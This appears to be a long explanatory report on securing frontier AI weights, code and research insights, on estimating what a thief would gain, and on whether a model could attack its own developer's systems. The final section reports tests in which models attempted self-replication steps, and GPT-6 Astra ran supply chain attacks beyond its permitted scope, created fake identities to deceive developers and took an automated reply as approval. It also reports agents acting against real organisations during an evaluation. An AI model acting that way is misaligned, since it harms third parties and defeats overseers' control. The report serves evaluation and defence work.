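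SL5 would put training, and at least part of research, on a network with no outside connection. The copies that serve customers would sit in tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device and concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centres at this level. It gives builders a target but doesn't show that any data centre has reached it.

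The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident in finding that a company falls short of SL2, but a finding that its defences would stop an OC4 operation depends on which experts are right. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which is a reason to doubt any claim that a company is "SL3 certified".

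### Why know-how is harder to contain

Rules that limit access to weights work because most people who use a model never need to read its files. A researcher can prompt the model, fine-tune it and measure the results through a restricted interface. Insights can't be protected this way, because researchers have to understand a technique to use or improve it. They keep that understanding when they go home, attend conferences and eventually move to other employers.

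An insight's value also doesn't indicate how hard it is to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which is simple enough to leak in a phone call or a chat at a party. Their experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly obtain insights through exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, among other routes. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

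The 2026 report extends the earlier framework with five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five attacker classes. Each level starts from the corresponding measures for protecting weights and adds others. The main tool is *compartmentalisation*, dividing knowledge so that each person has only the part they need.

- ISL1 adds little beyond basic protections such as software that detects intrusions.
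- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the developer has a set procedure for departing employees.
- At ISL3, the developer labels documents by sensitivity and creates formal compartments with lists of authorised people. It bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research and monitors information that moves between compartments.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that even an administrator in one can't read another's files. The developer restricts international travel, soundproofs rooms, and may plant false information to trace a leak. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.
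- At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff can't work on insights remotely, and the developer may house them on site.

Those last measures would change working life at AI companies and could slow research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different projects. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working towards SL5, argues that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also considers US security clearances too slow for the industry. The experts in the 2026 study generally accepted that strong measures were necessary against the top attackers and that they were disruptive, but disagreed about whether protecting a given company's insights justified the disruption.

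A developer can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an organisation might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Strict protection for insights and weak protection for weights would make less sense, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A report that gives a company a security level is therefore incomplete unless it says which asset the level covers.

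### What each kind of evidence proves

*Documents and certifications* show what a company has promised and, at best, what a certifier checked on a particular date. RAND draws on two US government standards, one for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information (at SL3) and one for cloud services (at SL4). Compliance with either is useful evidence about the controls it covers, but neither was written with a researcher in mind who can write code that reads a model's weights one at a time.

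In a *configuration review*, the assessor examines the systems themselves, checking which accounts can open the weight files, whether the logs record each access and whether anyone can edit those logs afterwards. This is much better evidence than a policy document, but it can go out of date within hours. A review should catch mistakes like the one that exposed Anthropic's Claude Mythos draft, if the data store is on the inventory. At SL3 the review is effectively continuous, because the developer keeps a protected reference copy of its security software and frequently compares the running systems with it.

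In a *penetration test*, specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope. As with tests of a model's capabilities, a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may have run out of time, lacked the skill or obeyed a rule that a thief would ignore. Two people working for two weeks put in roughly the effort of an OC2 operation, so their failure is little evidence that a crime syndicate would also fail.

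A *red-team exercise* imitates a whole attack and also tests whether the defenders notice. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, employee log-ins, and almost any further access it asks for. The testers need this head start because no commercial team can match the 100 specialists and the year of work behind an OC4 operation, let alone the resources behind OC5. Giving them access replaces the months a real attacker would spend obtaining it.

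Testers can take a similar shortcut when layers of defense are independent. Suppose a developer relies on a restricted interface and, behind it, a cap on outgoing data. The testers first attack the interface. Then the developer gives them a way past it, as if they had bought a zero-day, and they attack the cap. RAND counts the failure of either layer as a failure of the system's security, even if the other would have stopped the theft. This is strict, but an attacker at these levels may well have a way through one barrier that the developer doesn't know about.

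*Insider tests* start with a working account. They check whether an ordinary engineer can read the weights, approve their own change to sensitive code, or use an emergency override to skip the second approval, and whether anyone would notice an unusual download. Assessors should also check whether staff know how to report concerns about a colleague and whether anyone follows them up. RAND cites a US Defense Department study in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data.

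*Tests of outbound limits* measure how quickly the weights could be copied out of the protected environment. The assessor can put random data the size of the weights inside and try to move it out by every available route. At SL4, RAND also recommends running software inside the environment that constantly tries to contact an outside server, so that the developer learns quickly if the isolation fails. The results apply only to the routes tested, and don't cover somebody walking out with a storage drive or customers distilling the model from its answers.

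A *supply-chain review* covers the outsiders that security depends on, such as cloud companies, contractors, equipment makers and open-source programmers. At SL3, RAND requires any supplier that can reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer. A review that stops at direct suppliers can miss a lot. One software standard that RAND uses at SL4 doesn't cover the other packages a program relies on, so the developer has to check the entire chain separately.

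An *outside audit* can draw on all of this evidence. Its main value is independence, which depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see. An auditor's conclusion may also be the only public finding about a developer's defences. Another RAND report, on compliance, describes four ways to organise oversight: standards that a government enforces on high-risk developers, government authorisation of developers for federal use, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with closer government help. An assessor who answers to a regulator has less reason to please the developer than one the developer can replace.

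### How long a theft would take

The size of a model's weights is a natural defence against theft because it slows copying. Mistral says its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying them would take about 23 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). At 1 Mbit/s it would take about 97 days, giving defenders many chances to notice.

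A 60-megabyte file of source code contains only 480 million bits. At 1 Mbit/s it is gone in eight minutes.

The last column of the table uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which allows outgoing data of up to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is about 13 kilobits per second.

| What the thief copies | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 5% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
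| Weights, 1.05 TB | 23 hours | 97 days | 20 years |
| The same weights at half a byte each, 525 GB | 12 hours | 49 days | 10 years |
| Source code, 60 MB | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 10 hours |

Limits on outbound data protect weights far better than source code, and they hardly protect know-how at all. If a limit were low enough that sending out the weights would take twenty years, the code could still be sent out overnight. A two-page description of a training method would take a few seconds to send, and a thief could memorise it instead.

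The second row is included because a thief can copy the weights at lower precision and still have a model that performs decently. Part of a model may also be enough to pose a danger. Transferring a quarter of these weights, stored at half a byte each, would take 12 days at 1 Mbit/s. To allow for such methods, RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the actual file.

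A limit also has to cover the total that all users take out. As one option at SL3, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One dishonest researcher would need more than 87 years to remove this model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 21 months, or about half that if the weights were stored at half a byte per parameter. But one researcher's monthly allowance would be enough to take out the source code 16 times.

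Tight limits can interfere with selling the product. At roughly four bytes per token, 13 kilobits per second is about 400 tokens of text per second, enough for perhaps a handful of customers at a time. The developer could spread its customers over many separate set-ups, but a thief could then take a different piece of the weights from each. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both sides seem to have a point, since a strict cap suits a research cluster, where few people need large outputs, much better than a service with millions of users.

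### What developers claim and outsiders estimate

Developers publish more about their planned security than their current security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists weight security among the elements their policies share. METR describes this element as the measures that companies *will* take. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 as its models cross capability thresholds, but this doesn't show how well the company protects its current models.

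Anthropic makes a firmer claim, saying it has implemented what its Responsible Scaling Policy called the ASL-3 Security Standard, which should protect its weights from most attackers. ASL stands for "AI Safety Level", and ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale that is different from RAND's SL3. A company's statement that it has met its own standard is also not an outside test.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her personal estimate, since the companies did not publish their levels. Her remark about weights on laptops fits the lower end of that range, because a developer with even one such copy would fail SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. The difference could reflect a year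 of steady improvement, or two people judging incomplete information differently.

If the 2026 estimate is right, leading developers can probably stop criminal groups and most insiders from taking their weights, but not a determined state. The estimate may still overstate how well they protect their know-how. If access to project details at OpenAI was as broad as The Indian Express reported, the company lacked the need-to-know sharing that RAND expects at ISL2, even if it guarded its weights well.

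### How assessments mislead

A company can satisfy a checklist even if its weights or source code are easy to steal. For example, its policy may require two people to approve every change to the code that handles weights, while the software still lets a senior engineer force a change through alone. An assessor who read only the policy would record the control as present. Assessors should also test whether controls block forbidden actions, for example by having one person try to approve their own change, or by trying to open the weight file from an account that shouldn't have access.

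Scope is another weak point. If a test excludes insiders and vendors, its result applies only to strangers who attack the developer directly. The omission may be honest, since RAND's own SL2 leaves out insiders, but people who read only a headline calling the company "secure" won't learn of it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The group reached a running model, not its weights, so the incident doesn't by itself contradict an estimate of SL3 for the weights. But it shows that a test confined to Anthropic's own staff and offices could have missed the route the group used.

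Companies may also point out that nobody is known to have stolen their weights, which is weak evidence of security because copying a file leaves the original in place and good spies try not to leave traces. RAND reports that most advanced attackers remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts also told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

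The lack of an alarm is stronger evidence that no one has stolen the weights if the company's monitoring catches most thefts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor initially puts the chance of theft at 20%. If the monitoring would catch 90% of thefts, the lack of an alarm lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%. A developer can estimate the real catch rate by having red teams stage thefts and counting how many its defenders notice. This estimate will be too high for OC5 attackers, who are better at hiding than the testers.

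Finally, the assessor should list the gaps that remain. For a hypothetical developer, the assessor might usefully report that the main weight store met the SL3 benchmark except for one vendor's account, and that ten testers with employee log-ins spent three months trying to copy a dummy weight file and failed. The assessor would add that nobody tested an OC4 attack or the copy at a customer's site, that 600 employees can read the training code, and that protection for insights is at about ISL2. How urgently the developer should close each gap depends on what a thief could do with the weights, code or insights it exposes.

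## How much capability each stolen item would give a thief

An evaluator estimates how much a theft would add to attacks by comparing what the thief could do with and without the stolen item. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the equivalent for model releases, *marginal risk*, as the amount by which a model raises risks above what attackers can already manage. Capability tests help measure what the stolen item adds, and a security assessment helps estimate the chance that a theft will happen.

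### What the thief could do already

In late 2026, an attacker can do a great deal without stealing anything. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee 2026, Epoch AI) describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A thief would gain very little from a stolen model that could do no more than this.

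Attackers can also open ordinary accounts with AI companies. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Companies that run closed models can watch for misuse and publish what they find, so criminals may be using open-weight models more than the documented cases indicate. Either way, the baseline should include whatever attackers can get from closed models despite their safeguards.

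The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang wants developers to specify six attacker attributes before testing, including technical skill, money and how long the attacker is willing to work. A state hacking unit can already write exploits. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects AI to help such units by supporting their operators and speeding up their work. A test that records only whether an attack succeeds would miss most of that gain.

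Evaluators need to put as much effort into getting results from the best open-weight model as from the stolen one. If they fine-tune only the stolen model, they will overstate what the theft adds. In a hypothetical example, an attacker solves 30 of 100 tasks with the open-weight model and 55 with the stolen one, so the theft appears to add 25 tasks. But if the attacker could have solved 40 by fine-tuning the open-weight model, the theft adds only 15.

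### What each item passes on

| Item | What the taker gains | What limits the gain | Test that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's full ability, with safeguards the taker can remove | Computing power and skill; the developer can't recall the copy | Attack tasks after fine-tuning the model to comply and to attack |
| Scaffold code | Better performance from a model the taker already has | The ability of that model | The same model and tasks in the taker's old scaffold and the stolen one |
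| Algorithmic insights | Better or cheaper models later | Chips, data, engineers and time | Training runs with and without the technique |
| API access | The model's ability within its safeguards | The developer can monitor the account and close it | Attack tasks on the finished product, with testers trying to get around its safeguards |
| Outputs used for distillation | Part of the model's ability, in a model the taker controls | The taker's own model and the number of outputs | The share of the gap between the two models that training closes |

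Stolen weights would give a thief the most capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to remove safeguards, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples. This evidence concerns open-weight models, but a stolen copy of a closed model would be just as easy to alter.

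Keeping a dangerous skill out of a model is the most durable safeguard, because a thief can't reactivate what the model never learned. Tse and colleagues therefore favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data. This may work less well for hacking than for other dangers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that many attacks come from general reasoning about how systems work, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. An evaluator should probably assume that a thief gets all of a model's offensive ability.

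The thief still has to run the model. Tse and colleagues think the computing power and expertise that the largest models require will mostly limit this risk to well-resourced groups. However, one such group could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Anyone estimating the capability gained should therefore state whether they assume the thief keeps the weights or releases them.

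A stolen scaffold helps a thief more if they have a capable model but poor software around it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, because attackers combine a model with a harness and tools. But a thief who already has a good scaffold may gain almost nothing from another. Someone who steals only the weights, without the scaffold, may at first do worse than the developer's tests predict.

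The value of algorithmic insights is the hardest to measure, because a test of the thief's hacking capability on the day of the theft would show no change. A developer could train two small models with the same amount of computing power, one with the stolen technique and one without, and compare them. It could also measure how much computing power the technique saves. Neither experiment directly measures how well the thief's next model will hack, and a technique that helps a small model may help a large one less. The thief's advantage ends early if someone else publishes the idea.

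For API access, the evaluator should test the finished product and also estimate how long an abusive account would stay open, because an attack that takes fifteen hours is no use to someone who loses access after two.

For distillation, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) uses a measure called *performance gap recovered*. It compares a weaker model's score before and after training on a stronger model's answers:

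performance gap recovered = (score after training − score before) ÷ (stronger model's score − score before)

Suppose the weaker model solves 20% of a set of attack tasks and the stronger one solves 60%. If the weaker model solves 30% after training, it has recovered a quarter of the gap. The paper's experiments were in a scientific field, not hacking, but the calculation works for any score. The researchers also repeated the training with answers the weaker model had written itself. Without this control, they might have credited the stronger model with an improvement that came from the extra training.

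Distillation may pass on some skills better than others. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is poor at writing exploits. Testing this conjecture would require knowing what Moonshot trained K3 on.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The closest public test of a thief's position used one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this *malicious fine-tuning*. The paper assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, strong training software and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars,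 but who could not have built a model of this quality from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to train the model out of refusing, rewarding it when it complied with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning it kept its general abilities.

For the cyber part of the study, the researchers then trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography, reverse engineering and web application attacks. The model had a terminal with penetration-testing tools and a web browser. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so the researchers blocked the sites that carried them. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test, along with five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

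The training achieved very little. The model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On the ranges, both it and OpenAI o3, the closed model used for comparison, failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints. On the challenges, o3 beat every version of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser hardly helped either, because even after training, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that would hurt any long task, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, and training on 264 hacking puzzles didn't fix the remaining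 weaknesses.

The researchers also tried training the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. No alternative added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts because nobody is watching, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

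Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. For cybersecurity, this conclusion rests on the comparison with o3, which refused only 0.7% of the cyber tasks, so an attacker could already get better help from o3 through an account. But OpenAI could cut off that access, which it can't do with gpt-oss. The comparison is also less relevant to an attacker who wants to work unobserved, because that attacker would otherwise have used another open-weight model. The study compared gpt-oss with three such models, but only in biology, and it didn't fine-tune them, so it probably underestimated what they could do.

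The researchers also acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, that their scaffolds were basic, and that some scores were uncertain by several points. A more elaborate scaffold or better data might have brought out more capability.

The study resembles a theft because the imagined attacker holds the weights, faces no monitoring and can afford to retrain the model. Its estimate could be too high for most thieves, who couldn't match OpenAI's training methods and staff, and too low for a state, which might have a larger budget and a private collection of vulnerabilities. A thief would also choose a developer's best model, and gpt-oss was weaker than o3. The small improvement from fine-tuning gpt-oss means that, for this model, tests of the ordinary version already came close to measuring what an attacker could extract. It doesn't mean that stealing a frontier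 model would bring a small gain.

That may not hold for newer models, which is a reason to repeat the exercise. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, say developers should treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, published its weights. But the British government's main comparison of open-weight and closed models in 2026 did not include adversarial fine-tuning.

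### How far open-weight models trail

AISI published that comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, looked for closed models that had performed about as well, and measured the gap as the time between the release dates.

The testers used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technical non-expert could solve the easiest, while the eight hardest would normally require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also gave each model ten runs, of up to 100 million tokens each, on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April.

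| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step range | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which on the range fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls on a range, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

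AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. A full-length range run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

Other measurements are roughly consistent with this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

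These figures show how long open-weight models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed. AISI warns that they don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication of how soon that might happen. K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten, three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. On average, though, it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On 41 browser vulnerabilities from ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

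This comparison comes close to measuring what a thief would gain, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, as a thief would, and K3 was about to become a free download. In July 2026, stealing one of the leading models would have given an attacker a much better chance of finishing a long intrusion than using K3, and the ability to write full browser exploits, which K3 didn't show. Some of the advantage in writing exploits may come from memorized flaws, since OpenAI's models did far worse when the company replaced ExploitBench's older flaws with new ones.

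Closed models have improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also lists reasons for caution, including that no security team responded to the attack and that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI says better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It has so far published results on this range only for OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't tell how far behind open-weight models are on it.

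### Why the gain shrinks, and why small gains still matter

Once anyone can download a model that attacks equally well, a stolen model gives the thief little advantage over other attackers. Stealing the same model therefore adds less harm when open-weight models are close behind it.

The thief's lead can be shorter or longer than the gap between releases. If open-weight models trail by six months and someone steals a model two months after its release, the lead is about four months. Stealing the model before its release makes the lead longer, and taking a month to set up the hardware makes it a month shorter. The lead can also end at different times for different attacks. For example, K3 had begun to complete AISI's weakly defended range while it was still failing at full browser exploits.

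A small difference can still be a concern. Each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can each add little and together add a lot. Wallace and colleagues warn that such a series could bring open-weight models to OpenAI's High or Critical level without any single large step, and Tse and colleagues make the same point about risks that compound. If, to invent a figure, each of ten releases made attackers 5% more effective than the one before, they would end up about 63% more effective, even though every comparison with the previous model would look reassuring.

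Developers can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as what attackers could do in 2024. They need both comparisons because marginal risk helps them judge how much one more release or theft would matter, but a hospital defending its network has to cope with the total risk, whichever models contribute to it. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and that time shrinks as the thief's lead shrinks.

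### A worked estimate

A rough formula combines the capability and security findings:

expected added harm per year = yearly chance of theft × added harm per month × months of lead

The numbers below are invented, and a "unit" of harm has no meaning outside the example.

| | Yearly chance of theft | Added harm per month | Months of lead | Expected added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2% | 10 units | 6 | 1.2 units |
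| Developer B | 10% | 2 units | 6 | 1.2 units |
| Developer B, shorter lead | 10% | 2 units | 1 | 0.2 units |

A and B get the same result for different reasons. A's risk comes mostly from the stakes, because it guards a dangerous model fairly well, while B's comes mostly from exposure, because it guards a weaker model badly. Under the replacement check, giving A a weaker model would change its harm per month, and moving B's model to better-protected servers would change its chance of theft.

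Halving any of the three factors halves the result, so a developer should look for the cheapest one to reduce. B might get from 10% to 5% by closing a vendor's account and deleting stray copies. For A, getting from 2% to 1% might mean stopping a well-resourced state group, which could cost far more. A might do better to limit how much its model learns about attacks, if it can do so without spoiling the product.

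The equal totals also don't show how bad a single theft would be. One theft from A would do 60 units of harm, and one from B would do 12. If nothing changed for ten years, A would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft, and B about 65%. A government that could recover from 12 units of harm but not from 60 would be right to worry more about A.

None of the inputs is known precisely. The chance of theft may be the least certain, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about the higher security levels. If A's true chance of theft could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, its expected harm could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.8 units. The formula also assumes that the thief's advantage stays constant for six months and then vanishes. If the advantage shrank steadily to zero over that time, the harm would be half as large. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing developers, or one developer's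 options, than for producing a number to publish.

In the last row, open-weight models have nearly caught up with B's model, and the expected harm falls to a sixth of what it was. B did nothing to cause this drop, and a thief still has a 10% chance of getting in each year. The thief could take source code, insights or customer data that would still be valuable whatever open-weight models are released. If B trains a much stronger model next year and keeps it on the same servers, the estimate will go back up.

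## When the model itself could attack the systems around it

In the estimates above, the thief was always a person or a group. But a model that can break into networks may itself run on the network that holds its developer's weights and source code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out safeguards against severe cyber harm from both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. Whether a model succeeds in attacking the systems around it depends on whether it tries, how skilled it is, and how strong the defences are. An experiment on such an attack therefore tests the model's skill and the defences together, though evaluators otherwise try to assess them separately.

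### Capability, propensity and containment

Evaluators need to measure three things to understand such an attack. *Capability* is what the model can do when evaluators ask it to attack and help it perform well. *Propensity* is how often, under stated conditions, the model does something it is able to do. The relevant conditions here are that nobody asked for an attack or that the instructions prohibited one. *Containment* is the set of technical limits on what a running model can reach.

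CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (acting against the intentions of its developers and users). For instance, it might follow a criminal's instructions. A model can also ignore its instructions but lack the skill to do damage.

| Measurement | What testers vary | What they hold fixed | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model | The tasks, tools and budget, with an instruction to attack | A model that refuses looks incapable |
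| Propensity | The model, its instructions or its scaffold | The opportunity to break the rules | A model without the skill looks well behaved |
| Containment | The defences | The strongest available attacker, with an instruction to get out | A model that never tries makes the defences look strong |

No single measurement is enough. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment in 2% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. It escapes ten times in 5,000 runs. Its successor tries in only 1% of runs but succeeds in 30% of those attempts, so it escapes 15 times in 5,000 runs. The developer could truthfully report that the new model was better behaved, even though it escaped more often.

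### Whether a model could copy itself

In *self-exfiltration*, a model copies its own weights out of the systems that hold them. In *self-replication*, it also gets the copy running somewhere else. To self-replicate, the model would have to reach the weight files, move them past any limits on outgoing data, obtain computers with suitable chips, probably pay for them, and install the copy there.

In AISI's controlled tests of abilities that self-replication requires, models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, Computer Weekly's article on AISI's December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report, adds that AISI saw early signs of such autonomy-related abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

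The rise is evidence about capability, but it doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping from its developer, because the tests don't include the developer's real defences and the testers ask for the behaviour. As with other long attacks, models may also succeed at the separate steps more often than at the whole job. But the figure predates the models of 2026, which are much better at long attacks, so it is probably too low for them.

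The size of the weights would slow a model trying to steal them as much as it would slow a human thief. A cap on outgoing data is useful here because it doesn't require estimating the attacker's skill, though it works only if the attacker can't get access to the equipment that enforces it.

### Tests of whether models stay within scope

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a simulation that AISI reported in September 2026, in which models carrying out a security test could also attack software outside the test. A pre-release version of Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security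 reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and no real system was involved.

The percentages include only completed attacks, so they reflect both propensity and capability. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it never tried, or because it tried and failed. Counting attempts too would help separate these explanations.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply arguably invited these attacks, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

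According to AISI, the main limitation is that models may detect that they are in a simulation. A model that does might attack more freely because nothing is real, or behave better because it is being tested, so the result could be biased in either direction.

Astra's result was very different in OpenAI's own test. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built a *honeypot* version of ExploitGym, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its assigned scope. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0.0% of the time. It reports rates of under 1% for GPT-6 Cyber and about 5% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, its specialist security models. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber is surprising because the two have nearly the same hacking ability, and the two pairs of figures are comparable only if the test conditions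 were the same.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from Socket, a company that sells software security, criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that undercut its picture of a better-behaved model. The accompanying system card did describe those findings. It also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can learn to stay within bounds in one kind of situation and still exceed them in another. OpenAI added a similar warning to the card six days after publication, writing that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

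Even a small rate matters if a developer runs enough agents. At a rate of 1%, 1,200 runs would produce 12 cases on average.

A model's propensity to attack also depends on the software around it. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it uses for research models with the scaffold and instructions of Codex, its coding product. With the Codex set-up, the propensity to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than one-hundredth of its level with the research instructions. This suggests that customers' agents are less likely to break out than the same model in a laboratory test. It also means developers study their most capable models in the set-up where those models most need containment.

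### When there was no barrier to break

Two other incidents from 2026 can look like escapes, but in both of them the agents already had internet access.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI identified 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. OpenAI says two of the 19 involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The agents' instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker.

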